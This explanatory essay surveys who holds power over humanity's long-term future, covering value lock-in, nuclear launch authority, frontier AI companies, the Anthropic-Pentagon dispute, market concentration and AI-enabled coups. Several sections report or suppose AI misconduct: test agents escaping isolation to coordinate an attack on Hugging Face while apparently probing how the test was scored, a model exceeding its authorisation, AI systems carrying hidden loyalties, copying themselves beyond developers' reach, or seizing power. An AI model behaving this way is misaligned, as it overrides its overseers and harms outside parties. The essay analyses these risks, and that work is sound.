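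Other technologies would let people stay in power longer or control their successors. If rulers could stop ageing or copy their minds into computers, death would no longer remove them. In MacAskill's example, Stalin fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People who could design their biological or digital descendants could choose values that those descendants would never want to change. A dictator might need no secret police, and even a democracy might make the moral prejudices of its time permanent. People might also modify themselves, for example so that no evidence could weaken their faith. Someone with a preference such as "I want to obey my teacher, and I want to keep wanting this" would resist later doubts about it.

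A global concentration of power would remove the kind of competitors that have overthrown regimes in the past. Space settlement could remove the threat of conquest even if power stayed divided. MacAskill thinks a star system would more likely than not be much easier to defend than to attack, because an invader would have to move its forces across light-years of space and the defenders could probably see them coming long in advance. If so, whoever first acquired a star system, whether by reaching it before others or by winning an auction, could keep it indefinitely.

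An actor need not have all these technologies at the start. A world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure itself for another 20, then use those 20 to secure itself for 40 more. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it is an example of the falling rate of collapse described above. The framers of the US Constitution might turn out to have achieved it if the United States one day builds liberal principles into institutions enforced by AGI.

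Lock-in usually means that a feature of the world has become so stable that nobody can realistically reverse it. MacAskill finds this too narrow, because a dictator might always be able to change course but never want to. He prefers the definition from Finnveden and colleagues, under which a feature is locked in once people have become much less uncertain about how it will eventually turn out, even if it keeps changing.

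The same interpretation applies to his estimate that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. If the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, the variance is 2,500. A fall of a third by the end of the century would typically mean that the chance of the good future had moved from 50% to about 79% or about 21%. The outcome would be much less uncertain, but not settled. He expects most of the fall to come from causes other than human extinction and AI takeover.

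The estimate is a personal judgment, not the result of a model, and it depends heavily on what AGI will make possible. It also doesn't measure how much power anyone has, since a chaotic race to settle space could determine a great deal about the future without any of the racers being able to choose the result.

### Doubts about lasting control

The economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of the argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). Cities, nations, clubs and firms can live indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but people keep altering it and it tends to stop working well. Hanson concludes that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. He thinks only a sudden takeover by a single AI could impose fixed values everywhere, and he doubts this will happen. Even if it did, he expects the winning AI to meet competing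 aliens within roughly a billion years. He also warns that a central authority strong enough to prevent lock-in could easily cause it.

The plan to reload the original AGI answers part of this objection, because no city or firm has ever been able to consult an unchanged copy of its founders. But an unchanged copy would still have to apply old rules to situations its makers never imagined, and small differences in how it applied them could have large effects. A dictatorship that lasted Hanson's billion years would also still be an existential catastrophe.

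One reader of MacAskill's online summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, argued that designing new beings and modifying oneself would act like faster evolution, so actors who fixed their values would lose to those who could still adapt. This is persuasive as long as competition continues, but a world government or easily defended star systems would stop much of it. Another reader doubted that distant settlements could stay in contact often enough to keep one culture. This is a good objection to the idea of a single permanent ideology, but a weaker one to the claim that the first owners of star systems would have lasting influence, since their descendants could develop in different directions and still owe their position to the original division.

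The hardest problem may be knowing which lasting changes would be good. Tarsney distinguishes the claim that nobody can make a large and lasting difference from the claim that nobody can tell which actions would make a good one. Even experts often predict political and economic events badly, and their accuracy falls as they look further ahead. Very small differences in a complex society's starting conditions may also grow into large ones. Tarsney finds few cases of anyone predicting the effects of their choices even centuries ahead. An actor who can permanently change the future but can't tell which choice leads to which outcome has an enormous effect but very little power, like Greaves's helper at the roadside.

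### Whether this century has unusual influence

Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", because humanity has acquired the power to destroy or transform itself and has not yet spread to other planets. To test this idea, *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill 2020) defines a time's influence as the expected good a person could do by directly spending one unit of resources then. A hunter-gatherer whose choice of path happened to determine all later history would have lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one, because they could not have known that the choice mattered.

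The definition is meant to help altruists decide whether to spend money now or save it, so it excludes investment. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows to about 17,000 times its original size in 200 years. Spending it today makes sense only if today's opportunities are exceptionally good.

MacAskill considers rapid growth the best argument that people today are unusually influential. If the world economy grew by even 2% a year for another 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's global output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow eventually, which makes the present a rare period. If humanity's future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, they are more likely to encounter one while inventing things quickly. But this argument applies about equally to this century and the next few.

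His main argument against the idea is based on how many people may live in the future. If there are a trillion trillion of them, a person chosen at random has a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential. Only extraordinary evidence could overcome such odds, and he thinks informal arguments about AI and pandemics are far too weak. People also tend to exaggerate the importance of their own time. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The king succeeded, but his dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after he unified China. But Li Si was not entirely wrong, because later dynasties kept reviving the imperial system until 1912.

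Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that this calculation assumes humanity will survive, when the reason for calling our time a hinge is that it might not. If N is the number of people alive now or in the future, in millions, the starting probability should be the average of 1/N, not 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. That possibility alone contributes

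$$0.1\times\frac{1}{7{,}700}\approx\frac{1}{77{,}000}$$

which is about thirteen trillion times MacAskill's figure. Raising 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 still requires evidence that is over 8,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. That is a lot to ask of informal arguments, but it is no longer absurd.

MacAskill's later estimate is also in tension with his earlier scepticism, though the two are compatible. The expected reductions in variance over all centuries can't add up to more than the total variance, so if this century accounts for a third of it, at most two others could match that. But a century can settle a great deal about the future while giving altruists few good ways to influence it.

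## Which actors count as powerful

None of these measures identifies every actor with power over humanity's future. CINC does not cover companies, and a survey of Soviet experts in 1961 would probably have missed Arkhipov. The table lists the main candidates and the measure best suited to each.

| Actor | Basis of power | Best measure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a nuclear-armed state | Authority to order a launch | Gap between best and worst choices | Other people have to carry out the order |
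| Company developing frontier AI | Models, researchers, computing capacity | Counterfactual effect on existential risk | Rivals can go ahead without it, and governments can restrict it |
| Fossil fuel producer | Reserves, influence on climate policy | Persistence | Other producers can replace its output |
| Large funder | Money it can move between causes | Counterfactual effect of its grants | Recipients do the work |
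| International body | Expertise, rules, legitimacy | Persistence | States have to cooperate |
| Small group or lone individual | Dangerous knowledge, or a critical position | Gap between best and worst choices | Few resources |
| Humanity as a whole | Everyone's resources together | Range of goals within reach | No procedure for choosing |
| AI system | Skill, speed, number of copies | Range of goals within reach | People may be able to shut it down |

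### The president and the launch crews

A US president would normally consult advisers before using nuclear weapons, but he can ignore all of them. To order a launch, he tells the Pentagon's command centre which plan to carry out and proves his identity with a code from a card he carries. The command centre then sends an encrypted order to the launch crews. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2016 that land-based missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after the president gave the order.

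The crews could refuse, but a few refusals would make no difference. Blair explained that five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and that any two crews can launch all of them. At least four crews would therefore have to refuse. If each had an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that they would stop the launch is

$$5(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5\approx 0.05\%$$

If every crew had a veto, the figure would be 41%. Real refusals would not be independent, because all the crews would receive the same order. Even so, the rule leaves each crew with much less power than an officer with a veto.

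Crews can check that an order is authentic, but not that the president has a good reason for it. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Senior officers are in a better position to object. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that the military could refuse an illegal order, but when a senator asked, he said he didn't know what would happen next.

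The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) scores whole countries, so it doesn't capture the US president's power to order a nuclear launch. The US would get the same score if a launch needed a vote in Congress. A list of weapons suppliers wouldn't capture this power either. FJehn reports that just 28 companies produce and maintain American nuclear weapons, but none of them can order a launch.

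FJehn also suggests that the US military may be the largest single contributor to global risk, because of its arsenal, its carbon emissions and its work on autonomous weapons and surveillance. This list of capabilities doesn't establish how much risk the military adds. If only the United States gave up its nuclear weapons, the risk of nuclear war might fall, or it might rise because a rival became bolder.

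### Companies that develop frontier AI

Only a few companies can afford to develop the most capable AI models. FJehn names OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek as the largest, but Google belongs on the list too. These companies rent much of their computing capacity, so counting the chips they own understates their power. Estimates of existential risk are a better measure of it. Companies made up half of the top ten in the Effective Institutions Project's long-term ranking, though that result depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be.

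Developers can withhold their own systems without anyone's permission, and they did so several times in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

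These decisions show that developers have the power to prevent, but only over their own systems. By 25 September OpenAI had halted training of its most capable models, and within a week 9to5Google reported that Google had announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. If several companies could each build a dangerous system, one company can't prevent it from being built by stopping alone.

Competition also makes developers less willing to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to coordinate its pace, which suggests that no single company can set the pace by itself.

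### When a government and an AI company disagree

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, is the best recent test of who prevails when a state and an AI company disagree. The company's terms for military users of its AI model, Claude, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both uses matter for the long-term future because a ruler with automated surveillance and weapons would need the cooperation of fewer people.

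The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's restrictions on military use of Claude were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or alter or shut down a model the military had already deployed. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two.

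On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's leaders that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would bar the company from government work as a "supply chain risk", a label usually reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court noted that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential in the second.

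Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth then issued formal designations under two laws. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about how this would affect them. The company feared that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

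The California court suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The federal appeals court in Washington deferred more to the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in wartime. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

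The outcomes differed partly because the cases involved different laws. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation of a product by "any person". The majority in Washington held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. Its ruling considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought that this law, like the one in the California case, required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

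The government can therefore keep Anthropic out of military contracts, while the California injunction blocks the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to grant the rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

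By Dahl's measure, the threats gave the government almost no power over Anthropic's terms, because the company kept both restrictions. But OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same day Trump issued his order, so Anthropic's refusal probably affected who supplied the military's AI much more than what the military could do with it.

Anthropic had some leverage because its models were hard to replace. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the day after he signed the designation, his under secretary emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Several agencies kept discussing how to use Mythos, a later Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. This leverage would shrink if rivals caught up.

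The government never invoked the Defense Production Act, which might have been its strongest weapon, and Anthropic had no way to use what might have been its own, switching Claude off. The California court intervened after a month, so nobody learned whether the company could have survived the full ban. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, a record according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). A company in a country without independent courts might do much worse. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them.

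The largest effect may be on companies that never have such a dispute. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans. If so, some will drop their restrictions before anyone threatens them, and a researcher looking for open conflicts would miss these cases.

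### Producers, funders and international bodies

Fossil fuel producers have unusually lasting effects, because some of the carbon dioxide from burning their products stays in the atmosphere for many thousands of years. FJehn attributes the great majority of emissions to about 100 producers. The 2017 *Carbon Majors Report* linked 100 producers to 71% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988, but about nine-tenths of those emissions came from customers burning the fuel. If one producer closed an oil field, others would replace part of its output, so its share of emissions overstates its counterfactual effect.

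The industry's influence on opinion may matter more. FJehn mentions that it financed large misinformation campaigns for decades. An inventory of oil reserves would not measure this kind of power. If such a campaign delayed climate policy by ten years, the extra carbon dioxide would keep warming the planet long after the campaign ended.

A large funder's power is flexible because it can move its money from one cause to another. Measuring power by resources captures this flexibility but can overstate the funder's power, since other people have to turn its grants into results. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear risk, decided to stop funding it. Researchers and campaigners lost an important source of money, but no government had to change its arsenal. Funders have more effect when they pay for something that nobody else would. In the 1950s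 Katharine McCormick paid for most of the research that led to the contraceptive pill, when governments and companies were reluctant to fund it.

International bodies can have lasting effects with little money and no army. The World Health Organization coordinated the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and nobody has caught the disease since 1978. But the campaign depended on governments to let vaccinators in and on the Soviet Union and the United States to provide vaccine. States can withhold such cooperation in a crisis. A health security expert whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed doubted that agreements would hold then, because governments that produce something vital would put their own citizens first.

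Humanity as a whole could do more than any of its members. If everyone cooperated, people could dismantle every nuclear warhead or leave the remaining coal in the ground, so a goal-range measure gives humanity the highest score. But humanity has no procedure for choosing among these goals, so it barely counts as an actor. It comes closest to being one when nearly all governments adopt the same rule. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Affordable substitutes made that agreement much easier than giving up nuclear weapons would be.

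### Small groups against large institutions

Researchers disagree about whether to worry more about small groups that want to destroy the world or large institutions that might do so unintentionally. In two 2018 papers that FJehn summarises, the philosopher Émile Torres imagines a button that would instantly kill everyone and asks who would press it. Most terrorists would not. For example, rebels who want to free their country have no reason to kill the people they hope to free. Torres identifies four types of people who might press it.

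| Type | Reason for pressing the button | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic terrorists | To bring on a promised end of the world | James Ellison, an American militia leader who thought a race war would hasten Christ's return |
| Misguided moral actors | To end all suffering | Extreme believers in the view that only preventing suffering matters |
| Radical ecoterrorists | To save the Earth from people | The Gaia Liberation Front, which favoured a pandemic that would kill only humans |
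| Idiosyncratic actors | Personal hatred or a private mix of beliefs | Eric Harris, one of the Columbine school killers |

Torres adds two hypothetical types: hostile extraterrestrials and a superintelligent machine with the wrong values. Calling some actors "misguided" assumes that a long future full of happy people would be worth the suffering in it, which those actors deny.

The button test measures only what people want, not what they can do. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman found no group with both the will and the means, which suggests that real omnicidal power is rare, though a literature search could miss a group that kept its plans secret. They recommend making society more resilient as well as watching dangerous groups. The evidence about motives is also unreliable. Meggitt argued in 2020 that groups such as ISIS use apocalyptic language partly to attract recruits or improve their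 bargaining position, and that how much they talk about the end of the world varies with their fortunes.

In *Agents of Doom* (2021), Luke Kemp attributes most of the risk to a few large institutions, including military-industrial complexes, fossil fuel companies and big technology firms. No individual can build a nuclear arsenal or noticeably warm the planet alone. These institutions can contribute to a catastrophe without wanting one, because they keep the profits from dangerous activities while everyone shares the possible harm. Torres and Kemp are therefore partly answering different questions, since Torres asks who would deliberately cause a catastrophe if they had the means, and Kemp asks who might create those means for other reasons.

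Sandberg and Nelson's model of bioterrorism supports Kemp's emphasis even for deliberate attacks. Resources help at every step, so in the earlier five-step example it took more than 200 weaker actors to match one stronger one.

The usual reply, which Sandberg and Nelson accept, is that technology may make the steps easier. If new tools raised the weaker actors' chance at each step from 30% to 70%, four such actors would match the stronger one. But the tools would have to help with nearly every step. If they made one step certain and left the other four at 30%, it would still take about 73 weaker actors to match the stronger one. New tools could also help the stronger actor, or the people trying to stop an attack. For now the evidence favours Kemp's view, but a small group's power could grow quickly if one technology made most of the steps easy.

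### Malevolent leaders

Someone who enjoys cruelty can do far more harm as the head of a government than as a lone terrorist. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann call people "malevolent" if they score very high on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that such people often rise to power, partly because they tend to be obsessed with power and fame. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are their main examples. With advanced AI, a ruler like these might control the whole world permanently.

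Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that political instability or extremist ideology may explain these rulers' atrocities better than personality does. They also suspect that historians notice more signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. But they point out that some people who rose to power in autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, behaved much better. They are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders increase broader dangers such as war between great powers.

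The best evidence that individual leaders matter comes from Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken's (2005) study of 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of these deaths had little to do with the economy, so any consistent change in growth afterwards was probably due to the change of leader. Growth changed significantly after autocrats died, but not after democratic leaders did. The study shows that replacing one person can change a country's course when few others can stop that person, though not that malevolence was responsible or that the effects lasted for centuries.

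### The institution or the person at its head

One way to decide whether an institution or its leader is the actor is to ask what would change if someone else had the job. The authority to order a nuclear strike belongs to the presidency and passes to each new president at once. But the decision to order one in a crisis could depend heavily on who is president. An analyst could treat the office as the source of the power and the person as the one who chooses how to use it. Counting them as separate actors would count the same power twice.

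A leader's formal position can be a misleading guide to their power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal authority, but the company would have been worth little without its staff. If AI systems had been able to do the employees' work, the threat would have put much less pressure on the board. Stead and Hobbs think that loyal AI systems could free company leaders from their boards and senior executives, just as they could free rulers from their generals.

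Institutions do not always act as one, either. For a few days in early March 2026, the Department of War was too broad a unit to count as a single actor, because Hegseth was declaring Anthropic a threat to national security while his under secretary was still exchanging draft contracts with it. The California court described these as two separate courses of action within the government.

### AI systems that act outside their instructions

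Sometimes nobody in an institution chooses what its AI systems do. The AI evaluation organisation METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another during a test, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

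The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. By that standard the agents were actors, even if they weren't conscious, because they coordinated and got round obstacles in pursuit of an aim that OpenAI had not given them. Counting them as actors with some power to cause harm doesn't excuse OpenAI, which trained them, designed the test and had the power to prevent that harm, for example by isolating them better.

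A system that disobeys its user is not always an actor in this sense. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version with its ordinary safeguards. Anthropic had built those safeguards, so it had largely decided what Claude would refuse. By contrast, in the attack on Hugging Face, no person or institution had decided that the agents should do what they did.

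The number of actors involved is also unclear. If all 700 agents would have responded to a new obstacle in the same way, an analyst could treat them as one actor. If they would have argued and pursued different plans, they were closer to many separate actors. In either case their power did not last, because OpenAI moved to contain them once it discovered their actions. An AI system that could keep copies of itself running beyond its developer's reach would have much more lasting power, even if it were no more intelligent.

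## From individual power to concentration of power

Concentration of power is the degree to which few actors hold power. It depends on how power is distributed among all actors, so one actor can become more powerful while power becomes less concentrated. In 1948 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and had about 50. It now has about a hundred times as many, but eight other countries also have them.

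Measuring concentration requires shares that add up to 100%. Shares of resources, votes or voting power do, and so do Shapley values, but counterfactual effects often don't, as in the example of the two launch keys.

### Counting effective actors

The usual index comes from economics. If $s_i$ is actor i's share, written as a fraction, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is

$$H=\sum_i s_i^2$$

If someone picked a vote at random, put it back and picked again, H would be the chance that both votes belonged to the same holder. With n equal actors, H is 1/n. Its inverse is therefore the effective number of actors, meaning the number of equal actors that would give the same H:

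$$N=\frac{1}{H}$$

Competition authorities write shares as percentages, which multiplies the index by 10,000. In an example from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, four firms with 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of a market score 2,600, which is equivalent to about 3.8 equal firms. The department considers a market highly concentrated above 1,800, which is equivalent to fewer than about 5.6 equal firms.

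The answer depends on what the analyst measures. In the earlier company example, Anna has 50 votes, Ben has 49 and Clara has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass.

| Measure | Anna | Ben | Clara | H | Effective actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.490 | 2.04 |
| Banzhaf power | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.440 | 2.27 |
| Shapley-Shubik power | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.500 | 2.00 |

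Power is slightly less concentrated than votes on the Banzhaf measure and slightly more concentrated on the Shapley-Shubik measure. The gap between the concentration of votes and the concentration of power can be much larger. If Ben sells Anna one vote, the effective number of actors stays at 2.04 by votes but falls to 1 by either power index, because Anna can now pass any proposal alone.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Akimitsu (2026) calculated the index for each step in producing AI. The last column below converts his results into effective numbers.

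| Step | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 companies |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 companies |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 companies |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 companies |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | about 10,000 | 1 company |
| Gallium production | 9,804 | 1 country |

Akimitsu finds much higher concentration among the suppliers of AI companies than among the companies that develop the models, although public debate focuses on the latter. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. The danger for chipmakers is losing their gallium supply altogether. A higher price would hardly matter, because gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost. China banned gallium exports to the United States in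 2024.

The figure for AI models is less reliable because it comes from OpenRouter, a single service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a survey in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces. Even if the three had equal shares, the index would be at least 2,580, or at most 3.9 effective companies. Programmers who use OpenRouter may choose different models than large firms do.

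Counting countries instead of companies changes the result even more. Akimitsu's index for individual developers, based on the number of frontier models released in 2025, was about 490, which is equivalent to 20 developers with equal shares. But Chinese organisations released 48% of those models and American ones 41%, which is equivalent to at most 2.5 countries with equal shares. The count by country is the better measure if governments can direct the companies on their territory. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War suggests that the US government can only partly do so.

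### What the indices leave out

Economists warn against inferring market power from concentration, since a firm may have a large share because its products are better and lose it as soon as they aren't. For the long-term future, it is a more serious mistake to assume that power is dispersed because measured concentration is low. Ten equal companies score a competitive-looking 1,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but if they secretly agree on everything, they act as one company and should score 10,000. Companies might also act alike without any agreement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that a fault in one widely used AI service could make many businesses fail at once. An index that counted those businesses separately would not reflect this risk.

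Dependence can make power less concentrated than it looks. ASML is the only company in its market, but it gets the mirrors for its most advanced machines from one German supplier, Zeiss, and needs the Dutch government's permission to export the machines, so at least three organisations can stop a sale.

An index of shares also doesn't measure how much power a group has in total. Suppose 100 people have equal power, so the effective number of actors is 100. AI systems that no human controls then take over 95% of all decisions, and the people share the remaining 5% equally. The effective number among humans is still 100. If the analyst counts the AI systems as well, the result depends on how many there are. With one system, the effective number falls to 1.1, but with 1,000 equal and independent systems it rises to about 1,080, meaning that power is less concentrated than before even though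 people have lost nearly all of it.

### Extreme concentration

Stead and Hobbs avoid some of these problems by defining extreme AI-driven power concentration without an index. Their definition has three parts: AI enables one actor or a small group to gain power, they severely disempower a majority of people, and this becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Applying the definition to a monopoly, a dictatorship and a dominant state shows how much each part excludes.

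A company that used its AI to take over the whole market for AI services would gain great power. But it would disempower a majority only if it exploited this position, for example by dictating terms to governments that could no longer run hospitals or collect taxes without its systems. Even then, the result would not be entrenched if a court could break the company up, as the US Supreme Court ordered for Standard Oil in 1911.

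North Korea's government has severely disempowered its people since 1948, and nobody has yet been able to reverse this. But it did so without AI and rules only about 0.3% of humanity. Stead and Hobbs write of "global disempowerment", so "a majority of people" presumably means a majority of everyone alive. If so, an AI-run dictatorship confined to any one country would not qualify, even if it were permanent. Twenty such dictatorships that together ruled most of humanity would qualify only if their rulers counted as one small group.

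From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power and made perhaps half of the world's manufactured goods. It didn't use this position to disempower most of humanity, and a Soviet test ended its nuclear monopoly. A state with a lasting lead in AI could meet all three conditions, even if it stayed a democracy. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so its voters could share power equally among themselves while the other 96% had none. Forethought doubts that such a country would stay democratic once its economy and army no longer needed people.

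The definition usefully separates having power from using it to do harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentration of power alone does not show that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe also has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove rulers' dependence on their supporters. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a handful of people might be able to take over a country by themselves.

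Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 95% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI systems that always obey replace 90 of the officers, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and few plots need everyone to obey. Even so, replacing officers with such systems leaves fewer people who might refuse.

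Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three main risk factors:

- **Loyalty to a leader.** An institution might build AI systems that obey the person at its head and not its rules. A president with an automated army of this kind could ignore an election result without asking any general to agree.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone with access to training might make a system loyal to them in a way that tests don't reveal. If the system later helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and governments might buy the results without knowing.
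- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government might be the only ones able to use systems that far surpass everyone else's at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design.

Exclusive access would matter most if AI progress became much faster. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months of fully automating AI research, if returns to research stayed at the levels estimated from past data and nothing else held progress back. A company three months ahead of its rivals would then have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues conclude that checks on power could fail, because they work only while no actor can vastly outthink the others. They also warn that a state expecting a rival to gain such a lead might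 attack first.

Much of this may not happen. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and it is unclear whether a shortage of computing capacity for experiments would prevent the acceleration. AI systems might also surpass people in a few fields long before the rest, which would give institutions time to respond. If courts, opposition parties and other countries had comparable systems, nobody would have exclusive access. This last objection is persuasive for products that companies sell, but companies first use their most advanced systems internally, so outsiders may not know what those systems can do.

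Developers could also make AI systems refuse to help. Forethought suggests requiring systems to obey the law and reject requests related to coups, and securing them so that even senior executives can't remove these limits. These refusals would have to be consistent. *PowerBench* (2026) tests how much language models help users who want to shift power, and whether the answer depends on the user's nationality or language. It also reports that Piedrahita and colleagues found that eight models generally favoured democratic values and leaders, but were friendlier to authoritarian figures when questioned in Mandarin.

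It is hardest to specify when an AI should refuse orders in the cases that matter most. After a disputed election, for example, both candidates may claim that the law is on their side, and an AI-run army that obeyed the law would have to decide which of them was right. Whoever wrote the army's instructions, or could change them, might in effect choose the winner.

Another objection is that the AI systems might keep the power for themselves. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a successful coup would at least be evidence that people had learned to align AI, since the systems would have taken over a country and then handed it to the plotters. But the commenter thought an attempted coup would make it much easier for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust their systems with force and could not easily have other people supervise them.

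History supports the claim that rulers fall when their supporters desert them. The claim that AI could replace those supporters is a forecast, and few of the jobs that would matter in a coup have been automated so far. Divided loyalties, thorough testing and shared access, the three safeguards that follow from this forecast, would be sensible even if it is only moderately likely to be right.

### Whether one power is safer than many

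The best argument that concentration of power could itself cause existential catastrophe is that it removes the means of correcting mistakes. When power is divided, people can flee a bad government, rivals can defeat it, and other countries can demonstrate better ways to live. Under one lasting world power, an error in its values would affect everyone and might never be corrected. Forethought describes how such a power could arise without a coup. If a single project built superintelligent AI much faster than anyone else, AI labour might soon make up more than 99% of the economy. The project's board would have had to decide what the AI should obey, so the board might end up governing the world, and other people would regain power only if the board gave it back.

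The usual reply is that divided power has dangers of its own. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI system. Because it has no rivals, it could prevent arms races and wars between great powers and make everyone follow the same safety rules.

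Bostrom made the case for stronger control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Suppose a million people could build such a weapon, and that each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them would do so that year is

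$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 63\%$$

To bring this down to 1%, the number of people able to build the weapon would have to fall to about 10,000.

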